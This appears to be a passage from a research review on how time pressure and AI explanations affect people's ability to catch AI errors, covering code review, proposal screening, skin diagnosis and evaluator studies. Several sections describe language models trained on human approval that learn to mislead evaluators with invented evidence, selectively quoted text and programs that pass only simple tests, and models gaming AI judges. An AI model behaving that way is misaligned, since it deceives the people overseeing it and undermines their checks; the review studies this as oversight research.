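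The result depends on pay never falling below zero. A $200 fine for each missed error would motivate the reviewer as much as a $200 bonus, and a reviewer who caught every error would never pay it. But few people would take a job on those terms. The model also assumes that reviewers who try harder find more errors, whereas the threat of losing money made Haduong and Smith's hotel-review judges slower without making them more accurate. It also leaves out professional pride, which presumably keeps some reviewers checking even when they aren't paid to.

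Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for each one caught. In the example above, planting errors in 5% of outputs with a $40 bonus would make every check worth $2, however reliable the AI was. The employer would pay an average of $2 per output in bonuses instead of $200. Planting errors would also make errors more common, which should move the reviewer's threshold in the right direction. The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from natural ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes.

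### Code review after output doubled

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by how many pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got approved and merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

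Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. As with the minute that students spent in the drug reference, the amount of careful checking seems to have stayed about the same while the work increased. An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, since a small and obviously correct change may need no comment.

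Reviewers hadn't singled out AI-written code for less attention. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge.

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, more slowly than the number of pull requests. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. This is decent evidence that the company did not start shipping a lot of code that broke quickly, because engineers would have had to undo or repair it.

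Reverts can't show how often reviewers approved faulty changes. For a change to end in a revert, it has to be faulty, a reviewer has to let it through, and then someone has to notice the fault and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty, reviewers approve 30% of those, and engineers later revert half of the faulty changes that got through. Reverts then make up 1.5% of all changes. If better AI tools cut the share of faulty changes to 5% while tired reviewers approve 60% of them, the answer is still 1.5%, although the wrong-acceptance rate has doubled. (These figures are invented.)

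Some faults never lead to a revert. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and nobody has a reason to revert code that works but is hard to maintain. If people read less of the code, they may also notice fewer of its faults, which would keep reverts low even if the code were faulty.

He and colleagues did not randomly assign reviewers' workloads, and the tools, the models and the review process all changed during the same months. They also did not study how the reasons given for a change affected its approval. The company could measure its wrong-acceptance rate by planting known bugs in some pull requests, as Yin and colleagues propose for annotators, and then compare reviewers with long and short queues.

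## Written explanations against bare recommendations: innovation screening and skin diagnosis

People who screen funding applications also face long queues. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, compared how screeners in a field experiment responded to AI verdicts with and without reasons. MIT Solve, which funds socially useful start-ups, received more than 2,200 applications to its 2024 competitions, and its staff normally reject about half of all entries in a first round. In the experiment, 228 people made 3,002 first-round decisions on 48 entries about fairer access to health care. Seventy-two of them were Solve's own staff, judges and affiliates, and most of the others were business undergraduates.

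The AI, GPT-4, recommended passing 20 of the entries and rejecting 28. Each screener worked in two of three conditions: no recommendation, a bare recommendation, or a recommendation with the AI's written reasons. Solve judges entries on five criteria. Its staff regard three as objective, such as whether the applicant has at least a prototype. The other two are subjective, such as whether an entry is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

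The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's recommendation. Screeners in the first column never saw the recommendation, so their figures show how often people would have agreed with it anyway.

| AI's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |
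| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Written reasons made a reliable difference only when the AI rejected an entry on subjective criteria. In those cases, they raised agreement with the AI by 11.5 percentage points more than a bare recommendation did (p = 0.006), and the gap was the same size when Lane and colleagues controlled for differences between individual screeners. Among screeners who would otherwise have passed such an entry, about 27% rejected it after seeing a bare recommendation and about 42% after seeing one with reasons.

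A screener can check whether an application includes a prototype, with or without the AI's help. There is no similar check for whether the application is good enough, so the AI's reasons may be the most definite basis the screener has for that judgment. But the averages imply that only about 11 of the 28 rejections were on objective criteria, so the evidence that reasons make no difference for those criteria is weaker.

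Experts were as easily swayed by the AI's rejections as everyone else. Knowing how Solve's competitions work may not help much with questions of taste.

### A countdown for everyone

All the screeners had a two-and-a-half-minute countdown for each entry and judged 10 to 30 entries in a session. In a 2025 working paper on the experiment, Lane and Boussioux describe such rapid screening as a high cognitive load. It probably was, but the load was the same in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether the countdown made the reasons more persuasive.

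The reasons may have added to the screeners' workload. GPT-4 wrote around 200 words of reasons, apparently for each of the five criteria. At about 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, all five would take about four minutes to read, well over the time limit. Yet screeners spent no longer on entries with reasons than on entries without, so any time they spent reading the reasons must have left less for the entry itself. The reasons could therefore have raised agreement partly by giving people less time to form their own view.

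Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions, as a rough measure of how closely screeners examined an entry. When the AI gave reasons for rejecting an entry on objective criteria, each 2.7-fold increase in clicks was associated with 33% higher odds that the screener would overrule it and pass the entry, compared with the pattern among people without AI. When the AI gave a bare rejection on subjective criteria, more clicks were associated with 19% lower odds of passing. Lane and colleagues suggest that screeners looked for the problem themselves when the AI gave no reasons, and didn't need to when it did.

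That is plausible, but screeners chose how much to click. Someone who already disagrees with the AI has a reason to look for evidence, so the disagreement may have caused the clicking. The total number of clicks also differed only marginally between the three conditions (p = 0.09).

### Were the extra rejections mistakes?

Agreeing with a rejection is harmful only if the entry deserved to pass, and there is no established correct answer for early-stage proposals. The researchers' conclusions about this have changed between versions of the paper. The first version, from 2024, compared the screeners' choices with ratings by outside judges. Screeners who saw bare recommendations chose better entries than both those without AI and those who saw reasons.

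In the second version of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report that both kinds of recommendation led to better choices than no AI, but adding reasons brought no further improvement. They also found that screeners agreed with the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and when its verdicts on the five criteria were consistent. They did not assign these features at random, so weak entries may have been easier to argue against. They add that reasons may have led screeners to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

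Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an August 2026 blog post by a technology consultancy, describes what appears to be a third version, which used four experts as the benchmark. Bare recommendations brought the screeners closer to the experts' verdicts, and adding reasons removed that improvement. With reasons, screeners passed fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but they also rejected "substantially" more that the experts would have passed. The rate of these wrong rejections is the closest this experiment comes to a wrong-acceptance rate, but Okoone gives no figures for it. The post is also a weak source. For example, it reports that evaluators accepted the AI's recommendations 67% of the time, but that average includes people who never saw them.

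In all versions, written reasons made people more willing to follow the AI's rejections but never led to better choices than a bare recommendation did.

### Moles, melanomas and plausible reasons

Skin diagnosis does have right answers. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures here come from the preprint.

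Each person judged 12 images with and without the AI, which was right about 10 of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how each kind of advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

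| | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

With only two possible answers, anyone who gets an image wrong when the AI is wrong has given the AI's answer. The second column therefore shows how much the advice raised the wrong-acceptance rate above the rate at which people would have made the same mistake without it. The rise was 14.6 points with the prediction alone and 21.1 points with a written explanation. In Xu and colleagues' statistical model, the extra harm from written explanations was only just significant (p = 0.035).

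Written explanations increased people's movement towards the AI's answer by about half, whether that answer was right or wrong. People seem to have deferred to the AI, and there was little sign that the explanations helped them tell good predictions from bad ones.

Even so, people with written explanations had the largest gain in overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. (The differences in overall accuracy between the four kinds of advice were not significant.) Suppose that the AI is right with probability a and that the changes in the table stay the same. Written explanations then give higher average accuracy than the prediction alone if:

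13.4a − 21.1(1 − a) > 8.6a − 14.6(1 − a)

This is true whenever a is above about 58%, so a developer who measured only average accuracy would conclude that written explanations were an improvement for almost any useful AI, even though they also made people accept more of its mistakes.

The same problem affects much of the favourable evidence on explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found that 23 of the 34 studies that measured an effect on clinicians' decisions reported a positive one. Only six studies measured safety, of which two reported positive results and two reported negative results. Decisions can improve overall even when acceptance of wrong advice rises, as Xu and colleagues' results show.

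People also followed poor written explanations. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, people with a written explanation still improved more than people with a heat map or similar images.

The written explanations rarely contained invented details. In one case, the AI had misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, and a lay reader can see some in the photograph, but judging whether there is enough to matter takes training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more tentative explanation might have misled fewer people.

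### Doctors with few right answers to lose

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph, with up to three guesses. Without AI, their first guess was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's suggestions raised that by 21.5 percentage points. The doctors gained least with written explanations (17.7 points) and most with the prediction alone (25.8), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

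When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted its mistakes, but accuracy on these images was only 11.5% without help, so it could not fall much. Each of the 153 doctors saw about 2.5 such images, so together they would have got about 44 right without help, or about 11 for each kind of explanation. That is too few to show whether written reasons lowered accuracy more than the other kinds did.

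Accuracy also misses some wrong acceptances in a task with so many possible answers. If a patient has neither eczema nor Lyme disease, a doctor who first suspects eczema and then switches to the AI's suggestion of Lyme disease has accepted wrong advice. Accuracy stays the same because both diagnoses were wrong.

To check whether expertise helped, Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if they got no image right when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the doctors (p = 0.037).

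This is some evidence that expertise protects people, but a doctor can count as deferential without following the AI. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI would still get all of those two or three images wrong about three times in four, so it is not surprising that deferential participants had also been less accurate before they saw any advice. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may well be true, but a definition of deference that also counts people who are often wrong would produce the same pattern.

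Written explanations seemed to help doctors judge how much to trust themselves. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without AI. For lay people, written explanations weakened this correlation when the AI was wrong.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half judged each image alone before seeing the advice. The others saw it from the start, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. People who start with the AI's answer may interpret the image to fit it, whereas those who have already judged the image can compare the AI's answer with their own.

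Final accuracy was about the same whether participants saw the AI's advice first or judged first, for lay people and doctors alike. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher when they saw the advice first, but the difference was not significant. Among doctors with written explanations, it was 19 points higher. Xu and colleagues report that seeing the advice first led to worse results when the AI was wrong, and they call their findings "clear evidence" for having clinicians judge first. "Suggestive" would be fairer, given the similar final accuracy and the problems with the deference measure.

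Swaroop's experiment with alien patients provides better evidence about people in a hurry because it tested participants with a timer. They accepted fewer bad recommendations when they had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

But judging first can make people too reluctant to accept correct advice, as in Berger and colleagues' data, and it takes longer. Some of Solve's screeners asked to form their own opinion before seeing the recommendation, and Lane and colleagues warn that this could require more time and effort for each entry. An evaluator with a long queue might enter any first answer just to see the AI's verdict.

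### More persuasive and longer explanations

Lane and Xu both compared reasons with no reasons, but neither varied how persuasive the reasons were. Marusich and colleagues did so in an experiment on predicting incomes and exam results. Neutral explanations increased reliance on GPT-4o's wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones, even though participants were told after every decision whether they had been right. Feedback may have helped with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but it may help less with these predictions, because a dozen facts about a student can't establish for certain whether the student passed.

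The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down considerably, though response times varied a lot from person to person. Timing began only once the full text was on the screen, so ordinary first reading doesn't explain the delay. People may have been rereading the text or deciding how to judge such an exaggerated argument. About 23% of those who saw either persuasive version did better than the AI, compared with about 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation or none, but the difference was not significant. The analyses of response times and wrong predictions were exploratory.

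A deadline would make people more vulnerable to an overblown argument if they use the extra time to resist it, but it might do them little harm if they are only confused.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied explanation length in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They asked 24 professionals to judge whether GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning questions were correct. Each answer gave a step-by-step analysis and then a conclusion. In seven of the answers, the researchers had reversed the conclusion but left the analysis unchanged. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length.

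| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers (F) | 75% | 46% | 69% |
| Accepted right answers (H) | 71% | 81% | 80% |
| d' | −0.12 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| c | −0.63 | −0.39 | −0.66 |

These rates come from the researchers' statistical model, and d' and c are calculated from them. People could tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well only when the analysis was of medium length. A short analysis may give readers too little to check, and a long one may tire or impress them.

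The result is fragile, however. Seven wrong answers spread over three groups leave only two or three in each, so one unusually obvious mistake could have produced the advantage for medium length. The 95% confidence intervals for wrong answers also overlap. Longer answers took longer to read, and Friedman and colleagues didn't separate the effect of length from that of reading time. They also didn't set a time limit, so the experiment doesn't show which length would suit people in a hurry.

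People accepted many wrong answers, even though the analysis contradicted the conclusion and they could have caught every error by comparing the two. Some people noticed the contradiction, and one complained of "a switch at the end". A real model's explanation usually supports its wrong answer, which makes the mistake harder to see.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice because checking it often isn't worth the effort. On their account, people choose between following the AI, solving the problem alone and using the explanation to check the AI's answer, weighing the effort of each option against what they expect to gain. An explanation will therefore lead more people to check, and fewer to accept wrong answers, if checking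 takes much less work than solving the problem, but it will make no difference if checking takes just as much.

In a test with mazes, an AI named one of four exits as the right one and was correct 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

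The first experiment, with 340 participants, varied both the load and the explanation. The mazes were 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares, with larger mazes being more complex, and the path was either highlighted or not. Without the highlighted path, people accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced wrong acceptances in hard ones.

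Next, the researchers made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted path with written directions ("left, left, up, right"). People given written directions accepted more wrong exits than those shown the highlighted path, and at least as many as those given no explanation. When the researchers made mistakes more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, the average rate of accepting wrong exits in hard mazes was zero. Only 15 people saw that version, but it shows that an explanation doesn't inevitably make people follow advice.

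In another experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them $0.50 than when it earned them $0.01. In the last experiment, people gave up more of their reward for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions. So they seem to have had some sense of how much effort each explanation would save.

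The account explains much of what Lane and Xu found. The AI's reasons for calling a proposal weak didn't give screeners a quicker way to check whether it was weak. A lay person could see that a mole was asymmetrical but had no way to check what that implied. A doctor has seen more moles and can check the same statement faster, which would explain any benefit of expertise.

But the maze task is unusually favourable to explanations, because the researchers wrote them so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. They note that explanations in practice are rarely this good, and that many only partly explain why a model made its prediction. A language model can write a fluent, apparently sound argument for a false answer.

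### What the account predicts for people in a hurry

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay, but not the time available. Their account is easy to extend, though. Suppose a correct answer is worth B to the evaluator, who believes the AI is wrong with probability p. A check takes t seconds and always finds a mistake, and each second costs the evaluator w. Checking is then worthwhile if:

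p × B > w × t

Time pressure raises w, the cost of a second, because a second spent on one item is no longer available for something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer is worth 10 cents and the AI is wrong 20% of the time, so a check gains 2 cents on average. Suppose also that a second costs 0.02 cents without time pressure and 0.1 cents with it.

| | Time needed | Cost unhurried | Cost hurried |
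|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the maze alone | 90 seconds | 1.8 cents | 9.0 cents |
| Follow written directions | 60 seconds | 1.2 cents | 6.0 cents |
| Trace a highlighted path | 15 seconds | 0.3 cents | 1.5 cents |

An unhurried evaluator will check in all three cases, since each check costs less than 2 cents, but a hurried one will check only the highlighted path. Explanations that are quick to check should therefore help most when time is short, and those that are slow to check should stop helping.

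Persuasion lowers p, the evaluator's estimate of how often the AI is wrong. If fluent reasons bring that estimate down to 5%, the expected gain from a check falls to half a cent. An unhurried evaluator will still trace a highlighted path, but a hurried one no longer will, so persuasion makes hurry more harmful. With written directions, the hurried evaluator had already stopped checking, and persuasion now stops the unhurried one too, so hurry makes no difference. The account can therefore predict either result, depending on how long a check takes.

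Two experiments already described come close to testing this account, but neither was designed to vary how long an explanation takes to check. In Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment, pressure seemed to cancel out the benefit of ChatGPT's reasons, as the account predicts for explanations that are slow to check. Tatasciore and Loft varied both transparency and time pressure, and transparency helped. The mazes would suit a direct test, because researchers can present the same wrong path as a line or as a list of directions, and would only need to add a time limit.

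## Evaluators with three or ten minutes to judge a model trained on human approval

In the maze experiments, the researchers decided what each explanation would look like. When developers train a language model on human approval, the training shapes the explanations and may unintentionally make wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two small models. (The evaluator who accepted made-up statistics about open-access journals took part in their study.) They compared outputs from before and after training under the same time limit, so they varied how convincing the outputs were but not the load.

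### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The first is true correctness, which developers want. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, so it is too expensive for routine use. The second is human approval, the verdict of an individual evaluator who is usually short of time. Training uses only the third, the training proxy, which is an automatic score that imitates human approval, such as a reward model's prediction.

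Because the proxy inherits people's weaknesses, a model can gain approval from both the proxy and people without becoming more correct. A model can also exploit a flaw in the proxy that people don't share. In one earlier case, a summarising model trained on a crude automatic score produced barely readable summaries. Exploiting this kind of flaw is less dangerous because people can see that the output is bad. Wen and colleagues were looking for tricks that work on the proxy and also on people.

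For questions about long passages, the researchers used two reward models as proxies for human approval. They trained the task-specific one on people's verdicts on answers that came with arguments, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests for that problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple.

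### Wrong-acceptance rates before and after training

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to the passage questions. They saw the passage, the question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, with outputs from before and after training. The evaluators never saw the same question twice and didn't know which model had produced an output.

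| | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | All outputs misjudged, before | All outputs misjudged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The wrong-acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each comparison, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model failing on different questions. If each output got one judgement, a rough 95% confidence interval for the increase is 11 to 38 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and 5 to 32 points for programs. Between 71% and 76% of the evaluators who judged answers, and nine of the ten who judged programs, made more mistakes on the trained models' output.

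Human approval of all outputs rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 for programs, while correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on this kind of training, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model.

These figures are enough to work out which outputs gained approval. Let A be the share of all outputs that evaluators approved, E the share they misjudged and p the share that were right. Approved outputs are either right or wrong, and misjudged outputs are either approved wrong ones or rejected right ones. So:

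wrong and approved = (A + E − p) / 2

right and approved = (A − E + p) / 2

The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points of all outputs. The figures rest on the assumption that p stayed the same except with the general reward model, where it fell by 1.8 points. An error of one point in p would change each figure by half a point.

| | Wrong and approved | Right and approved |
|---|---|---|
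| Questions, task-specific reward model | +11 | −5 |
| Questions, general reward model | +9 | 0 |
| Programs | +14 | 0 |

Essentially all of the extra approval went to wrong outputs, and the evaluators got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the task-specific reward model, they misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. In the quiz where Claude argued for right or wrong answers, by contrast, people followed Claude more than they followed humans in both cases.

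In signal detection terms, training seems to have made wrong outputs more convincing, while evaluators may have kept the same threshold for accepting them. In that case, both d' and c fall even though evaluators have not become more willing to accept outputs. A negative shift in c usually suggests deference, but it can be interpreted that way only when the outputs stay the same and the conditions change.

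The pay scheme may have raised all of these rates a little. A judgement on a passage question earned $3 if it was right and $1.50 otherwise. For programs, a verdict given with full confidence paid $9 if right and $1 if wrong, one given with 75% confidence paid $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" paid $2. If q is the chance that the verdict is right, full confidence earns 1 + 8q dollars on average and 75% confidence earns 2 + 2q, so full confidence pays better whenever q is above one in six. "Unsure" never pays more on average than a verdict with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues discouraged "unsure" answers deliberately, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. If Street and Kingstone are right that people under load are often undecided, this scheme turned some indecision into acceptance. But the scheme was the same before and after training, so it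 can't account for the increase.

### Did the evaluators just try less hard?

Wen and colleagues looked for signs that evaluators checked the trained model's outputs less carefully, perhaps because those outputs read more smoothly. On the passage questions, evaluators used the full three minutes for both the original and the trained model. On programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's outputs and 540 on the original model's. They also wrote slightly more, and more varied, tests for the trained model's programs.

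That makes it unlikely that they simply gave up sooner. But on the passage questions, time is a poor measure of effort because everyone reached the three-minute limit. An evaluator who wanted six minutes for a trained model's answer and four for an untrained model's would be recorded as spending three on each. The total time also doesn't show whether evaluators spent less of it checking the passage because they were following a more coherent argument.

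The program figures are more informative because the average was below the ten-minute limit, though only slightly. The extra 18 seconds may reflect test results more than effort, since evaluators can stop after a first test fails but have a reason to write another if their tests keep passing.

Wen and colleagues also screened their evaluators. They hired 45 people for the passage questions and dropped ten after a training phase, mainly those with very low accuracy, including some who agreed blindly with the model. They hired 20 people to judge programs and dropped ten for carelessness or for apparently using a chatbot. A less carefully chosen group might well have accepted more wrong outputs.

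If each program was judged once, ten people judging some 500 programs at about nine minutes each would have spent more than seven hours apiece. The workload was the same for both models' outputs, so the comparison can't show whether it affected their judgements.

### What made the wrong outputs convincing

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or even supported the other answer, and evaluators noticed. After training, the invented evidence fitted the argument better. The original model also tended to start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which the trained model did less often. When the trained model's reasoning was faulty, the flaw was usually a subtle confusion about what caused what. In other cases, the model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support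 the wrong answer, so evaluators could not detect the error by checking the quotation.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gives one reason why such arguments work. In that study, human evaluators of language-model answers tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that the evaluator wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first one. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator approved the trained model's program and rejected the original's. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators read the code less and relied more on tests, which these programs were more likely to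 pass.

Fluency explains only part of the result, because evaluators accepted more mistakes both in the arguments, which became easier to follow, and in the programs, which became harder to follow. In both cases, the quickest check stopped working. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about why people accept wrong advice, that should be enough to make evaluators accept more mistakes, since the remaining ways of finding them take more time.

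### Two simple tests as a stand-in for an evaluator

Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, then gave the programs to evaluators who mostly run simple tests. A program that handles easy cases and fails hard ones can earn that reward, so the setup may have made the increase in wrong acceptances almost inevitable.

They defend the rule by arguing that it predicted an evaluator's verdict about as well as another evaluator would have. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and an evaluator's was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between an evaluator's verdicts and true correctness.

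If two evaluators made mistakes independently, their verdicts would correlate only because both followed the truth, and the correlation would be 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The actual correlation was 0.63, so they must have made many of the same mistakes, which averaging their verdicts wouldn't remove.

A real reward model is also more complicated than a rule about two tests and might be harder to exploit. The program result is best read as showing what happens when a proxy copies the evaluators' shortcut almost perfectly.

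### Would more time have helped?

Training made errors harder to catch within three or ten minutes, but with no untimed group for comparison, the limit's own contribution is unknown. The measured rates fit very different possibilities, as this table with invented figures for unhurried evaluators shows:

| | Before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes (measured) | 41% | 65% | 24 points |
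| No limit, if hurry is the main cause (invented) | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| No limit, if hurry matters little (invented) | 38% | 62% | 24 points |

Time pressure probably reduced evaluators' accuracy considerably on the passage questions. The benchmark's answer key comes from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit, so the questions can't be impossibly hard for readers with enough time. Yet Wen and colleagues' evaluators misjudged more than 40% of even the original model's answers. The comparison is loose, because the people who produced the answer key saw no argument for an answer and the key combines several opinions.

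In the city-council experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people given thirty minutes were significantly better than those given ten at judging how relevant and trustworthy each document was and which side it supported. They were writing an essay rather than checking a model's answer, but the two tasks use a similar skill.

More time might help evaluators less when they judge programs. An evaluator who thinks only of simple tests can write ten of them in half an hour and still approve a faulty program. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

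The task-specific reward model was trained on verdicts from people whom an earlier research team had told to do their best with no time limit, so a time limit did not cause whatever weakness it had. Training with this reward model still raised the wrong-acceptance rate by 24 points, about as much as training on Chatbot Arena, where Wen and colleagues suspect that users often spend about a minute on a comparison.

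### The missing passages

The most damaging criticism is that the reward models scored answers without access to the passage the questions were about. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining the original code, which they had planned to build on. Without the passage, a reward model has no basis for scoring whether an answer is right, only whether the argument sounds good.

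The model in training also lacked information, because the code cut each passage from about 5,000 tokens on average to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it answered no in about 86–88% of cases. The model couldn't learn to be right on most questions, so becoming persuasive was almost the only way to earn more reward. In Chandna and colleagues' reruns, the trained models settled on one letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

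They then fixed the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but their own results don't fully support this. When they cut the text again and kept Llama 3.1 and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the new instructions must have mattered too. By their definition, the model had stopped exploiting the reward. But a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance would still be worrying, and this is roughly what Wen and colleagues had described.

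According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design because it resembles real human evaluation. A person with three minutes can't check a long article either. This comparison is partly right, but it exaggerates the effect of time pressure. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could at least search the passage for a name or a quotation, and they judged nearly 60% of the original model's answers correctly. A reward model without the passage is more like an evaluator who has no time to open it. Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never mentions the missing passages, but an easily overlooked appendix table does list the training inputs without them.

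The criticism badly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produced this behaviour, at least for the passage questions. The case is less clear for programs. About a third of the problem descriptions lost their endings, and the limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model. They also did not repeat the human study, and nothing they found casts doubt on the evaluators' verdicts. The evaluators had the whole passage and accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers, regardless of why the models wrote them.

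### The same pattern with other judges

If missing text were the only cause, the effect should disappear when the judge has all the text it needs. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small models to solve school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. The judge received the whole problem and the proposed solution, and immediately classified the final answer as correct or incorrect. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The table shows the results for a model with half a billion parameters under three judges from the same family.

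| Size of judge (parameters) | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

Accuracy did not improve under any of the three judges, and two of them came to accept nearly everything. A seven-billion-parameter judge accepted one answer, from a somewhat larger model, that was correct until the last line, where it wrongly added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. When Wang rewarded that larger model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The half-billion-parameter model made no detectable gain even with that reward, so the strongest judge may not be why it failed to improve.

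This supports Wen and colleagues' general mechanism without the missing passages. However, the study involved no people, and a person would probably notice that 5, 8 and 28 don't add up to 31. The judges had to answer immediately, so they roughly resemble hurried evaluators, but the study compared better and worse judges rather than judges with more and less time to think. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models in debate with each other keeps an AI judge's performance up for longer.

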